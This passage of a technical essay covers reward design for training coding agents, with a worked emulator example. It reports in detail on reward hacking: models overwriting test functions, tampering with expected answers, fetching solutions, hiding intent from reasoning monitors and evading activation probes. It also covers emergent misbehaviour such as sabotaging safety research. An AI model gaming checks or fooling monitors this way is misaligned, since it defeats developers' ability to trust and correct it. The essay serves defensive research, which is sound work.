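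To grade whole codebases, the team built an agent that turns the specification into a checklist, inspects and runs the program, and gives an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it, or tested individual functions without noticing that the program couldn't start. Some fixed the program's bugs before grading it, or explained away its failures. More detailed instructions helped at first, but adding even more rules made the agent grade worse.

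The team compared this agent's scores with results from the original projects' unit tests. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, the agent picked the best of up to four programs about 70% of the time. But its scores were much too generous. Programs it scored at least 8, the passing mark for quality, averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the unit tests. Some of the disagreement may arise because the tests don't cover the whole specification, but a program that fails so many of them probably has serious faults.

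Training on this judge's choices gave a modest gain:

| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.4 |
| Random sample | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Examples the judge scored 8 or higher | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All examples, with longer training | 19,050 | 24.8 |

Using the judge to select training examples raised the score by 1.9 points, but the score of the model trained on all the examples moved by two points or more between checkpoints, so some of that gain could be chance. The judge chose the examples only once, so the model couldn't learn through repeated attempts which outputs the judge rates highly, as it could in reinforcement learning.

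### A verdict that didn't last

Human judges can be too generous as well. In March 2026, a researcher at METR (2026) described asking Claude Opus 4.6 to build a text version of *Slay the Spire*, a card game with hundreds of interacting rules. The specification left out much of the original game. The model's version cost about $20. The researcher had guessed that the task would take an experienced engineer a few months, but later estimated that matching the quality of the model's version would have taken 2 to 8 weeks.

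After playing for about two hours, the researcher called the game mostly playable. The fighting felt familiar and the final boss was beatable, but the map was confusing, some enemies behaved wrongly, and many events were missing.

In July, the researcher examined the game more closely and found further, moderate problems. Most would take a long time to appear or would be noticed only by an experienced player. The researcher's general impression was that AI-made work, more than human work, often looks good at first but worse on closer inspection. Super Nintendo emulators also had hidden faults. For example, testers played *Air Strike Patrol* without noticing that a shadow was missing.

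A reward based on a two-hour session would have missed these problems, and an AI judge that plays for ten minutes will probably miss more. The designer can't delay every reward for months, but can have experts spend several days on a small sample of submissions. If the experts keep finding faults that the AI judge missed, the judge needs a longer session or a better list of things to try.

### How models exploit rubrics

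AI judges can assess more of what the user wanted than tests can, but they are easier to deceive. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score $J$ as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias (for instance, towards long answers or ones that praise themselves) and $\epsilon$ is random error. Random errors tend to cancel over many attempts, but bias doesn't, so a model can raise its reward by increasing $B$ without improving its work. Averaging several judges helps only against biases that they don't share.

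*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions, including medical ones, with a judge scoring its answers against a rubric. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on whether answers included particular things. The model had learned to write longer answers with more claims, whether or not they were right.

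A rubric for software can encourage the same padding. If a criterion is whether the program handles errors, the agent can wrap every function in code that catches errors and ignores them. It's better to have the judge disconnect the network during an upload and check that the program recovers. The judge should also treat comments and documentation as claims to check, since the agent can write them to persuade the judge.

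*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step. Leaving out 30% to 50% of them worked best. Scores from a stronger judge improved by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and the gap between its scores and the training judge's narrowed but didn't close. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training, so a designer could use both methods. These studies mostly used short written answers. A codebase gives an agent far more places to hide bad work, although checking how a program behaves is easier than checking medical advice.

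### Combining tests with a judge

Averaging the two scores lets an agent make up for failed tests by deceiving the judge. The table uses invented examples to compare three rules for combining the scores, which all range from 0 to 1.

| Submission | Tests | Judge | Average | Minimum | Judge's score if all tests pass, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but unfinished | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0 |
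| Unfinished, but deceives the judge | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stored answers to leaked tests | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Honest and finished | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Averaging the two scores gives a program that deceives the judge a higher reward than an honest unfinished one. The strictest rule rewards a program that stores the answers but not the honest unfinished program. Only taking the minimum ranks both honest programs above the others, because a high score from either the judge or the tests can't make up for a low score from the other. But the two scores need comparable scales. If the judge rarely gives more than 0.5, the tests will hardly affect the reward.

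The minimum also stops protecting the reward once a program passes every test, because the judge's score alone then determines the reward and the agent can gain only by raising that score. To limit this, the designer can set a modest pass mark for quality and give no extra reward above it. *Senior SWE-Bench* works this way, although it's a benchmark and not a training reward. A submission must pass all six of its checks, but the average quality score from two AI judges only has to be above 2 out of 5.

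Using the judge only to withhold rewards limits the damage it can do. In the earlier case, 2% of rollouts succeed honestly and 1% fool the tests, so 67% of rewards are genuine. A judge that catches four fifths of the false successes and wrongly rejects a tenth of the honest ones raises that share to 90%. If the agent then learns to fool the judge every time, the share falls to 64%, slightly worse than with the tests alone. A judge that could also award points for failed projects might do much more harm.

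Each extra check also rejects some good work. If six checks each wrongly reject 5% of good programs, and their errors are independent, together they reject 26%. Snorkel AI reduces this problem for one check, an agent that writes extra tests for each submission. Before accepting a task, Snorkel runs the agent three times on an expert's solution and three times on an unchanged project, and the agent must judge all six correctly. A designer can test a quality judge the same way, but should also include working programs with deliberately bad structure, because a judge that only detects missing work adds little to the tests.

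## Watching the training run, and what a flawed reward teaches

A verifier that withstood every attack before training can still fail during it, because each update moves the model towards whatever earned reward. Someone has to watch the run and notice when the reward stops measuring the work. Missing this can harm more than one project, since models that learn to cheat on one kind of task often cheat on others.

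### Signs of exploitation

The clearest sign of a flawed reward is that it rises while an independent measure of success stalls or falls. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small task. The model gets one file with an arithmetic puzzle, in which it must combine numbers to reach a target, and another with the test, and it can change both. The reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate check, which never affects training, measures whether the answer solves the original puzzle. In the worst runs, the reward climbed while true success collapsed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses the same arrangement for programming-contest problems, with a leaky evaluator for training and a strict one only for auditing.

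As with held-out tests, a gap can also come from ordinary bugs. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, many apparent hacks were buggy programs that had passed a weak test, so someone still has to read the rollouts that produced the gap.

Logs of the agent's actions can reveal attempts to cheat that don't affect the score. In *Steering RL Training*, a small model, Qwen3-4B, could pass any problem by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. After training, it cheated this way on about 79% of problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the test function. Comparing scores would not detect this. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports agents searching a repository's history for the accepted fix during training. *HACKTRACE* (2026) trains its monitor to recognise attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeed. The model's written reasoning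 is also worth reading. Rogero cites Thaman's finding that 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale for the exploit.

Sudden success on a task the model had never solved is another warning sign, because many such tasks have faulty tests. A designer can also deliberately add a few tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that any pass must be a cheat. On real projects that take months, passes are rare enough that someone can read each one. If 2% of rollouts succeed and another 1% earn false rewards, a batch of 64 contains about two rewarded rollouts. Reviewing both before the update costs very little compared with producing them.

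Doing this early matters because a cheat can take over quickly. The model in *Steering RL Training* went from almost never cheating to cheating regularly in 80 to 100 updates.

### The Qwen Team's behaviour monitor

*The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen Team, describes a monitor that examines how the agent reached its result. For each rollout, the monitor records the commands, network accesses, git operations, files opened or edited, and the final patch. It compares this record with a list of risky patterns, such as opening the original pull request or looking up the commit that contains the fix. For each pattern, the list gives the evidence to look for, what the agent might learn from the action, and how to respond. When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the training system penalizes individual tokens, which reduces the reward for the shortcut.

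After each training interval, an AI reviewer reads a sample of recent rollouts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and looks for new shortcuts. The team adds recurring ones to the list.

Before using the monitor, the team reviewed rollouts for overfitting to visible tests, which it found in 30% of them, and for several other behaviours. The table gives the full results. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it.

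| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the testing machinery | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Writing the patch around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fetching an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
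| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

Fetching solutions is the behaviour in this table most likely to spread, because it is associated with the highest pass rate. But the averages mix easy and hard tasks, so tampering could still raise the agent's reward on a task it can't solve honestly.

The team then compared training with and without the monitor. A clean pass is one that didn't trigger it.

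| Benchmark | Clean passes | Passes with a flagged shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The last column, the sum of the other two, fell on every benchmark. A developer who watched only the pass rate would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse, and might have switched it off. In the run without the monitor, clean performance also dropped sharply late in training, while the test pass rate could stay high.

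The weak point is that the same monitor helped train the model and then measured the result. A model that had found shortcuts missing from the list would also produce clean passes. The team could check for such shortcuts by having people, or a reviewer that never influenced the reward, read a sample of the clean passes.

### When the model learns to fool the monitor

Baker and colleagues (2025) gave an early warning about this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. As Khalifa and colleagues describe the work, OpenAI's o3-mini first learned obvious hacks, such as rewriting the grading scripts. Under stronger pressure, it learned to hide its intentions in its reasoning while still hacking at a high rate. Penalizing a model based on its reasoning can therefore remove evidence of cheating without stopping the cheating itself.

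Later work found that leaving the reasoning out of the reward isn't a complete solution. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) cites research in which supervising only the output also made the reasoning less revealing. Its own experiments repeated the same training setup with different random seeds, and among the runs with a very low monitor score, hacking ranged from rare to nearly constant.

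*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of monitors. It extended the experiment with the overwritten test function to ten runs for each method. One monitor was an AI judge that read the submitted code. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). With a simple penalty based on either monitor, the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

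The tricks that fooled the judge were simple. The model added an explanation after its code in 5% of hacks without a monitor and 29% with the judge, and printed test cases with labels in 5% and 21%. Each trick on its own was only slightly correlated with the judge's mistakes. With the probe, the model first used hacks that the probe already missed. Later the model's activations changed, so the probe gave lower scores to text it would have flagged before training.

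A monitor that made random mistakes worked better, even at 70% accuracy, because there was no pattern in its mistakes to exploit. A simple calculation shows when such a monitor makes cheating a bad bet. Suppose a cheat always passes the tests and that a pass earns 1. Let $g$ be the honest success rate, $d$ the share of cheats that the monitor catches, $f$ the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags, and $P$ the penalty. On average, cheating earns less than honest work if

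$$1 - dP < g - fP, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (d - f)P > 1 - g$$

In Wong and colleagues' example, $g$ is 35%, $f$ is 10% and the penalty equals the reward for passing, so the monitor has to catch more than 75% of cheats. On a long project where $g$ is 2% and $f$ is 1%, it has to catch more than 99%. Taking the reward away from detected cheats is therefore a poor deterrent when honest success is rare. Doubling the penalty on the long project lowers the threshold from 99% to 50%.

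But larger penalties also increase the incentive to fool the monitor. Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but that the model evaded probes more as the penalty came to dominate the reward. With a double penalty that rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated, and the model learned to give only wrong answers that shifted its activations away from what the probe detected.

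Several changes helped:

- More capable judges held up better in training, although all the judges had similar accuracy beforehand.
- Discarding the rollouts that a probe flagged, instead of penalising them, stopped the model's activations from shifting, though some runs still found hacks that the probe missed. With the AI judge, discarding brought no benefit.
- Easier problems reduced cheating without any monitor. All the runs cheated when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, but only 60% did when it could solve 49%.

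In *Steering RL Training*, an earlier version of this work with three runs per method, a probe penalty prevented cheating completely. The researchers trained that probe on examples of the same hack, while Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on other tasks. When Wong and colleagues used examples from the same environment, their probe suppressed cheating too. Such a probe is useful after a designer has found an exploit, but it offers less protection against one that nobody has seen.

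A second AI judge is also a poor independent measure. When the model learned to fool one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. For a software project, new tests from a reference program are much safer, because comments and explanations can't change their results. The Qwen Team's monitor has a similar advantage when it looks for recorded actions, because an agent that downloads a solution leaves a record of the network access in the log, whatever the agent writes about the download.

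### How a few bad examples become a habit

Developers often train a model to imitate successful examples before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts at their puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

Without these examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After imitating the examples, several of the others also learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate went from almost zero to over 96% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training, its cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

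The result doesn't hold for every model, since Llama 3.1 8B had the same bad examples and never learned to cheat. But the models that did learn had almost never cheated just before reinforcement learning, so measuring their cheating rate at that point would have given no warning. The designer also has to check the examples with a stricter verifier than the one that selected them.

The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, the share that an AI monitor classified as cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The model had apparently learned something more general than one trick, since it had learned to disable the puzzle's test but usually cheated on HumanEval by storing the visible answers.

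### Whether cheating leads to worse behaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also behaves worse elsewhere. The researchers taught models about some hacks, either through the prompt or through invented documents added to the training data. They then trained the models on coding environments from Anthropic's production training in which those hacks worked. Models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

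Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt hinted at the available hacks. In runs where the model learned to hack, its hacking rate reached nearly 100%, and its misbehaviour on unrelated evaluations rose at about the same time. In one of these evaluations, the model could invent a legal violation by a colleague to gain influence. In runs where the model never learned to hack, misbehaviour did not rise in this way.

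Both groups found that telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. The idea is that a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to see itself as breaking the rules. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained this way still hacked, but scored about the same on the misbehaviour tests as models that had never learned to hack.

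The permission seems to be needed during reinforcement learning itself. Jose and Stastny also tried training the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as acceptable. Its answers agreed with the documents, but after reinforcement learning it behaved worse than models that had learned to hack without this preparation.

Other replications found much weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models reliably learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but how much they misbehaved in other ways varied greatly. In one run, the model framed the colleague 65% of the time, while its average over all the tests was 12.8%. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation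 prompting.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wider variety of hackable tasks without telling them about the hacks. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS even replaced the program that ran the tests' commands with one that always reported success. Yet both scored about zero for misbehaviour on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed one of them, as it had before training.

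Yudelson and Ivanov consider the possible explanation that documents about reward hacking lead a model to see it as a character trait, while a model that discovers hacks itself learns only a set of techniques. Differences between the models or the training methods could also explain the results. Developers should therefore test for wider misbehaviour after an exploit rather than assume it has occurred. The evidence that cheating spreads to other coding tasks is more consistent, since Yudelson and Ivanov also found this.

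Inoculation prompting also doesn't make the rewards genuine. An agent allowed to cheat on an emulator project still learns very little about building emulators. In *Steering RL Training*, the method only partially protected against cheating after training, and results varied widely between runs.

### When models don't learn to cheat

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had trouble getting models to cheat. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models on them. The measured gap between the exploitable and secure verifiers grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of that gap came from honest mistakes. The models learned to hack at a useful speed only when the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

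How often models used exploits without being asked varied by model family. After training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B could find about 35% of the exploits of other kinds when asked to. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%.

The design of the tasks probably mattered as well. On Wong and colleagues' harder problems, overwriting the test function worked every time, and a Qwen 3 model with only 4 billion parameters learned to do it in every unmonitored run. EleutherAI's tasks had 26 kinds of exploit, so a model had to recognise which one applied. If this explanation is right, it is another reason to start by fixing the flaws that many tasks share.

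Slow learning doesn't guarantee safety in a longer run. The company Prime Intellect found that reinforcement learning can amplify hacks that start at a rate near 0%. EleutherAI has since studied ways to estimate the probability of very rare hacks. Developers could use these estimates to judge whether a model is on course to learn one.

### Finding an exploit in the middle of a run

When a reviewer confirms that the model has earned reward by cheating, the developer should stop updating the model and keep all the rollouts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar response to unwanted actions by a model already in use inside the company. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

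The developer should next repair the verifier and rerun it on the stored submissions to check that the known cheats now fail and honest solutions still pass. The developer should also search older rollouts for the same exploit, because it may have earned reward long before anyone noticed it. Then the developer should have the current model attack the repaired verifier, since the model may already have learned related tricks.

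The safest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to return to is the last one saved before the first rewarded cheat. Continuing from the latest one saves computing time, but if the model cheats on every attempt, every attempt will fail the repaired verifier and training will stall. Golechha and colleagues also saw some models stop cheating and later relearn it, so a drop in cheating doesn't show that the model has stopped for good.

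If the cheating began with bad examples from an earlier stage of training, even the run's first checkpoint will already tend to cheat. The developer then has to remove those examples and repeat that stage. The developer also has to keep cheats from the abandoned run out of future training examples, because in *Countdown-Code* a few were enough to teach a model to cheat.

Before resuming, the developer should test the chosen checkpoint on the repaired tasks and on a separate copy where the exploit still works. *Steering RL Training* changed the name of the test function in this kind of test, to make sure the model hadn't just memorised one name. If the checkpoint tries the exploit more often than the model did before the run, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint. The tests should also include unrelated coding tasks and checks for wider misbehaviour. Once training resumes,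 the monitor should look for the old exploit, and people should read every rewarded rollout until the run has passed the point where the cheating first appeared.

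## A worked example: rewarding an agent for building a Game Boy Advance emulator

Mechanize, the company that proposed training agents to copy existing programs, released a benchmark for this task in May 2026. The agent has to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch in Rust and compile it to WebAssembly (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026, *Introducing GBA Eval*). Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu treat benchmarks and training environments as essentially interchangeable. The two can share tests, but a training environment's tests also have to withstand a model that keeps learning from its scores.

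### How GBA Eval grades an emulator

The Game Boy Advance is well suited to automatic grading because the console has no source of randomness. It has no time-of-day clock or analogue controls, so anything that looks random in a game depends only on when the player presses each button. Two accurate emulators running the same game with the same button presses at the same times should draw the same pictures. Mechanize left out the few games whose cartridges contain extra hardware, such as a solar sensor.

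For the main tests, Mechanize recorded sequences of button presses that, for example, complete the first few levels of a game. The verifier feeds them to the agent's emulator and to Mesen2, an existing emulator, and compares their pictures frame by frame. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, also lists tests that run small programs to exercise the hardware and tests that compare the sound. The button-press replays count most towards the overall score.

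Replays can expose faults unrelated to drawing. Alyosha points out that in Fire Emblem, enemies near the bottom of the screen move correctly only if the emulator returns the right value when the game reads an address with no memory behind it. If an enemy moves to the wrong square, many later frames will probably be wrong too.

These replays have two weaknesses for training. They are fixed, so a model trained on the same ones over many updates can learn to fit them. They also reward agreement with Mesen2 rather than with the console. Mechanize says Mesen2 is widely regarded as one of the most accurate emulators of this console. Mesen was initially the closest on CiroteMark, but it was still 133 cycles off.

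### What agents have built with similar feedback

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, tried a smaller project soon after Carlini's compiler experiment. He thought Carlini should have given the agents documentation, so he had Claude Code collect facts about the Z80 processor from the internet, then started a new session that could use only those notes and some test programs. In 20 to 30 minutes, without any help, the agent wrote a 1,200-line Z80 emulator that passed the ZEXDOC and ZEXALL tests. A ZX Spectrum emulator took another ten minutes and ran the game Jetpac immediately.

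Loading games from tape was harder. The Spectrum reads a tape by timing changes in a signal, and the agent got the timing wrong. The agent also couldn't easily watch the screen's border change as data arrived. Sanfilippo told it to reorganise the code so the tape signal could change before each small step of the emulated machine, and loading worked a few minutes later. The finished emulator isn't cycle-accurate, because he had asked for one that runs a whole instruction at a time.

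In August 2026, pavkam described building an emulator of the ES-1841, a Soviet copy of the IBM PC XT. An agent left to work overnight had produced bad code that was far from correct. So pavkam collected chip data sheets and the machine's original start-up program, and had agents write thousands of tests. Many bugs still appeared only after hours of running. The most useful tests ran real software. One took the start-up program through all 14 phases of its self-test, and another started MS-DOS from a floppy disk image.

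One bug made a game draw its vertical stairs incorrectly. Pavkam suspected the video code, but the agent traced the fault to a processor instruction that fills a block of memory. The agent did the difficult debugging, but only after a person had noticed the drawing error. Nobody will be playing the game during training, so the verifier has to detect such errors.

Agents do much worse across a wide range of machines. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on EmulatorBench, in which agents build 16 emulators in Rust from a specification and a set of diagnostic programs, with no existing emulator to consult. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 0.275, where 1 would presumably mean passing everything. The software around the model also mattered, since GLM-5.2 averaged 0.208 in one setup and 0 in another. Prime Agent did reproduce the Sega Genesis and the Game Boy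 Color.

### A reward with five layers

A training reward for the Game Boy Advance task could combine five kinds of test. This design is an example, and its test counts, scores and prices are made up.

All five can use the interface that Mechanize added to Mesen2, which sets the buttons, runs one frame and returns the picture. Each test is then an ordinary game file, and the agent can organise its emulator in any way. WebAssembly also makes the submission easier to contain, because the program can reach files, the network or a clock only through functions the verifier supplies.

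The task description has to specify when in each frame a button press takes effect and how the console starts, or correct emulators will fail. If the agent's emulator applies a button press slightly later than Mesen2 does, the game may react a frame late and every later picture may differ. Startup can also differ, because some emulators run the console's built-in software and others replace it with their own code. The simplest way to make startup match is to begin every test at the game's first instruction and give both emulators the same built-in software.

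| Layer | Cheapest false positive | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction records from real consoles | Stored answers to known records | Newly generated programs |
| Timing tests | Wrong delays that cancel in the total | Newly generated programs with a different mix of instructions |
| Newly generated programs | A good processor on which games don't work | Unseen games |
| Unseen games with random inputs | Mesen2's own mistakes, copied | A second emulator |
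| Comparison with a second emulator | A mistake that both emulators share | Recordings from a console |

**Instruction records.** The designer writes a game file that loads chosen values into the processor's registers, runs one instruction and draws the result as black and white squares, one per bit. The processor's 16 main registers and its status register hold 544 bits, which fit on one screen because it has room for 600 squares of 8 by 8 pixels. The designer runs the file on several consoles to get the right answers.

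A test program that draws its raw result is safer than one that contains the expected answer and displays "pass" or "fail". An emulator could recognise the second kind and draw the word "pass". With raw results, only the verifier has the expected answers.

A test program can measure timing by reading one of the console's timers, which count clock cycles, before and after a sequence of instructions. Errors in two delays may cancel out in the total, as they did in research simulators, so the designer needs sequences with different mixes of instructions.

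The program can check when each event happens by changing the background colour while the console is drawing a line. The console draws one pixel every four cycles, so a change that comes eight cycles early moves the edge of the new colour by two pixels. Alyosha used a similar clue in a test picture of a castle, where a single brown pixel sticking out into the grass showed that a sound transfer had delayed the code controlling the picture. He checked the expected result on a Game Boy Player, a GameCube attachment that runs Game Boy Advance games. The attachment seems to blend successive frames, so the designer shouldn't require an exact match with its pictures.

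After the agent submits its emulator, a generator writes thousands of short programs that combine instructions, memory transfers, timers and interrupts. Mesen2 supplies the expected results. Tests like these find faults that careful programmers miss. In *An x86-64 backend for raven-uxn*, Keeter (2026) recalls that bugs remained in an earlier hand-written emulator until random tests compared it with a second version. But random programs seldom use the video chip the way games do, so an emulator could pass every test and still be useless for playing games.

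The verifier can test the emulator on unseen games with random inputs. If the replays are fixed, the easiest way to cheat is to store a table of frames. A one-minute replay has only about 3,600 frames, many of them nearly identical, so a compressed copy could be small. The table is useless if the verifier chooses new button presses after each submission. Purely random presses would rarely get past a title screen, so it's better to load a saved game, use recorded presses to enter a level, and then press buttons at random for a minute.

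The designer can catch patches for particular games by testing the emulator on small private games written for the purpose. The verifier can also run ordinary games with unused bytes changed, as in the earlier test for SNES emulators.

Many one-minute replays are better than a few long ones, because one early error can spoil the rest of a replay. If an emulator falls a frame behind after ten seconds, it may fail the remaining 50 seconds even if it makes no further mistakes. Alyosha played two recordings of amateur-made games on a console. The first, which lasted 78 seconds, stayed in sync, but the second, which lasted more than five minutes, lost sync about halfway through. The designer should still keep some long replays, because they are the best test of small timing errors.

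An emulator that never draws anything can also earn points. If 15% of the reference's frames are black because games are loading, it scores 0.15. Counting only the frames where the reference picture changes removes most of this credit.

**A second emulator.** The verifier runs each new test on Mesen2 and on another emulator, such as mGBA. It uses the answer if they agree and sets the test aside if they don't. Disagreements could be common. In results posted with the *Game Boy Advance Test Suite*, mGBA 0.8.0 passed 1,232 of 1,256 tests of memory transfers and NO$GBA 3.0 passed 1,060, so the two must have differed on at least 172. These are old versions, but the results show why the verifier shouldn't rely on a single emulator.

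Someone can then run the disputed tests on a console. *GB TAS Verification as Test Automation for Gambatte Speedrun*, by tikevin83, describes equipment for playing back whole games. A GameCube sends button presses to the Game Boy Player, timed by counting sound samples.

### The memorised emulator

A model could also pass by reproducing an emulator from its training data. This is hard to prevent because many emulators are public. Emulation General Wiki's *Game Boy Advance emulators* lists several open-source ones, and Ecosyste.ms' *Memetendo Unsafe Boy Advance* describes one that is very close to a finished answer to Mechanize's task. It is written in Rust, runs in a browser and passes FuzzARM, a public set of random processor tests.

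Cutting off the internet stops the agent from downloading such code. In *GameLogicBench*, Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) found agents copying from the original public repositories when they had network access. But without the internet, the agent could still write the code from memory, and if the resulting emulator worked, it would pass all five layers.

If a submission fails the same 24 transfer tests as mGBA 0.8.0 and gives the same wrong answers, the agent probably copied mGBA. Sanfilippo checked for copying by telling new Claude Code and Codex sessions that his Z80 emulator was probably stolen and asking them to find evidence. They found none, though an AI search could miss code translated from another programming language.

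A stronger defence is to change the machine. The designer could renumber some instructions and change the screen size and how the timers work, in both the specification and the reference emulator. An agent that remembered an existing emulator would then have to understand it well enough to adapt it. But no real console behaves like the altered machine, so the designer should use both versions.

The agent shouldn't inherit notes from earlier rollouts either. Karten and colleagues describe an agent that, while playing the factory-building game Factorio, found commands for putting materials directly into its machines. It used them despite a recurring anti-cheating prompt, then saved the trick as a reusable skill.

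### Combining the scores

Suppose a submission scores 0.9 on replays, 0.3 on hardware tests and 0.8 on sound, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its weighted mean is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.76$$

and its minimum is 0.3. The mean makes the emulator look fairly good, although it fails most of the hardware tests. It also makes a gain of 0.01 on replays worth as much as a gain of 0.03 on hardware tests, so the agent may keep adding fixes for games while leaving the timing wrong.

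The table adds two more submissions. In the second, the agent has rewritten the timing code, which breaks a few games that had worked only because two errors cancelled each other out. The third is much worse than the first at replays and sound. The last column is the weighted geometric mean of the scores, which is the product of each score raised to the power of its weight.

| Submission | Replays | Hardware | Sound | Weighted mean | Minimum | Weighted geometric mean |
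|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| Better timing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Much worse | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.36 |

The weighted mean penalises the agent for correcting the timing. The minimum rewards the correction but gives the original and the much worse emulator the same score, so the agent learns nothing from the difference between them. The agent could also break the sound without lowering its reward, as long as the sound score stayed above 0.3.

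The geometric mean ranks all three sensibly. It still needs adjusting for early attempts, because an emulator with no sound would score zero however well it ran games. The designer can avoid this by raising any section score below 0.05 to 0.05.

Even then, an unfinished emulator should earn only a small fraction of its geometric mean, and one that reaches a high threshold in every section should earn the full reward of 1. The threshold shouldn't be 100% unless every test has been confirmed on a console.

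### What scoring would cost

Suppose the verifier runs 1,000 one-minute replays and 3,000 generated programs that last two seconds each. Together these take 66,000 seconds of console time, or about 18 hours. According to Crowd Supply's *questions about game bubs clock speed answered*, the console runs at 16.78 million cycles a second and draws a frame every 280,896 cycles. The submission therefore has to emulate about 1.1 trillion cycles and draw 3.9 million frames.

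If the emulator runs at twice the console's speed on one processor core, scoring it takes about nine core-hours, which costs \$0.46 at an assumed price of \$0.05 per core-hour. An emulator that runs at a quarter of the console's speed would cost \$3.67 to score. The tests are independent, so 100 cores could finish in 6 to 45 minutes. Scoring a batch of 64 submissions would cost \$29 to \$235, which is very little for a project where a single rollout may cost hundreds of dollars.

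Recording answers from a console takes longer because the console can't run faster than normal speed. Running all 1,000 replays three times, to check that the results repeat, would take 50 hours on one console. That's practical for a fixed set, but if every batch uses new replays, their answers have to come mostly from emulators.

Staff would probably cost more than computing. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes a former employer with three months' worth of regression tests, which check that changes haven't broken anything. One or two engineers sorted the failures, rejected false alarms and repaired the test generator that caused them. A designer who generates thousands of programs for each batch would probably need someone to do the same work.

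### What the reward would still miss

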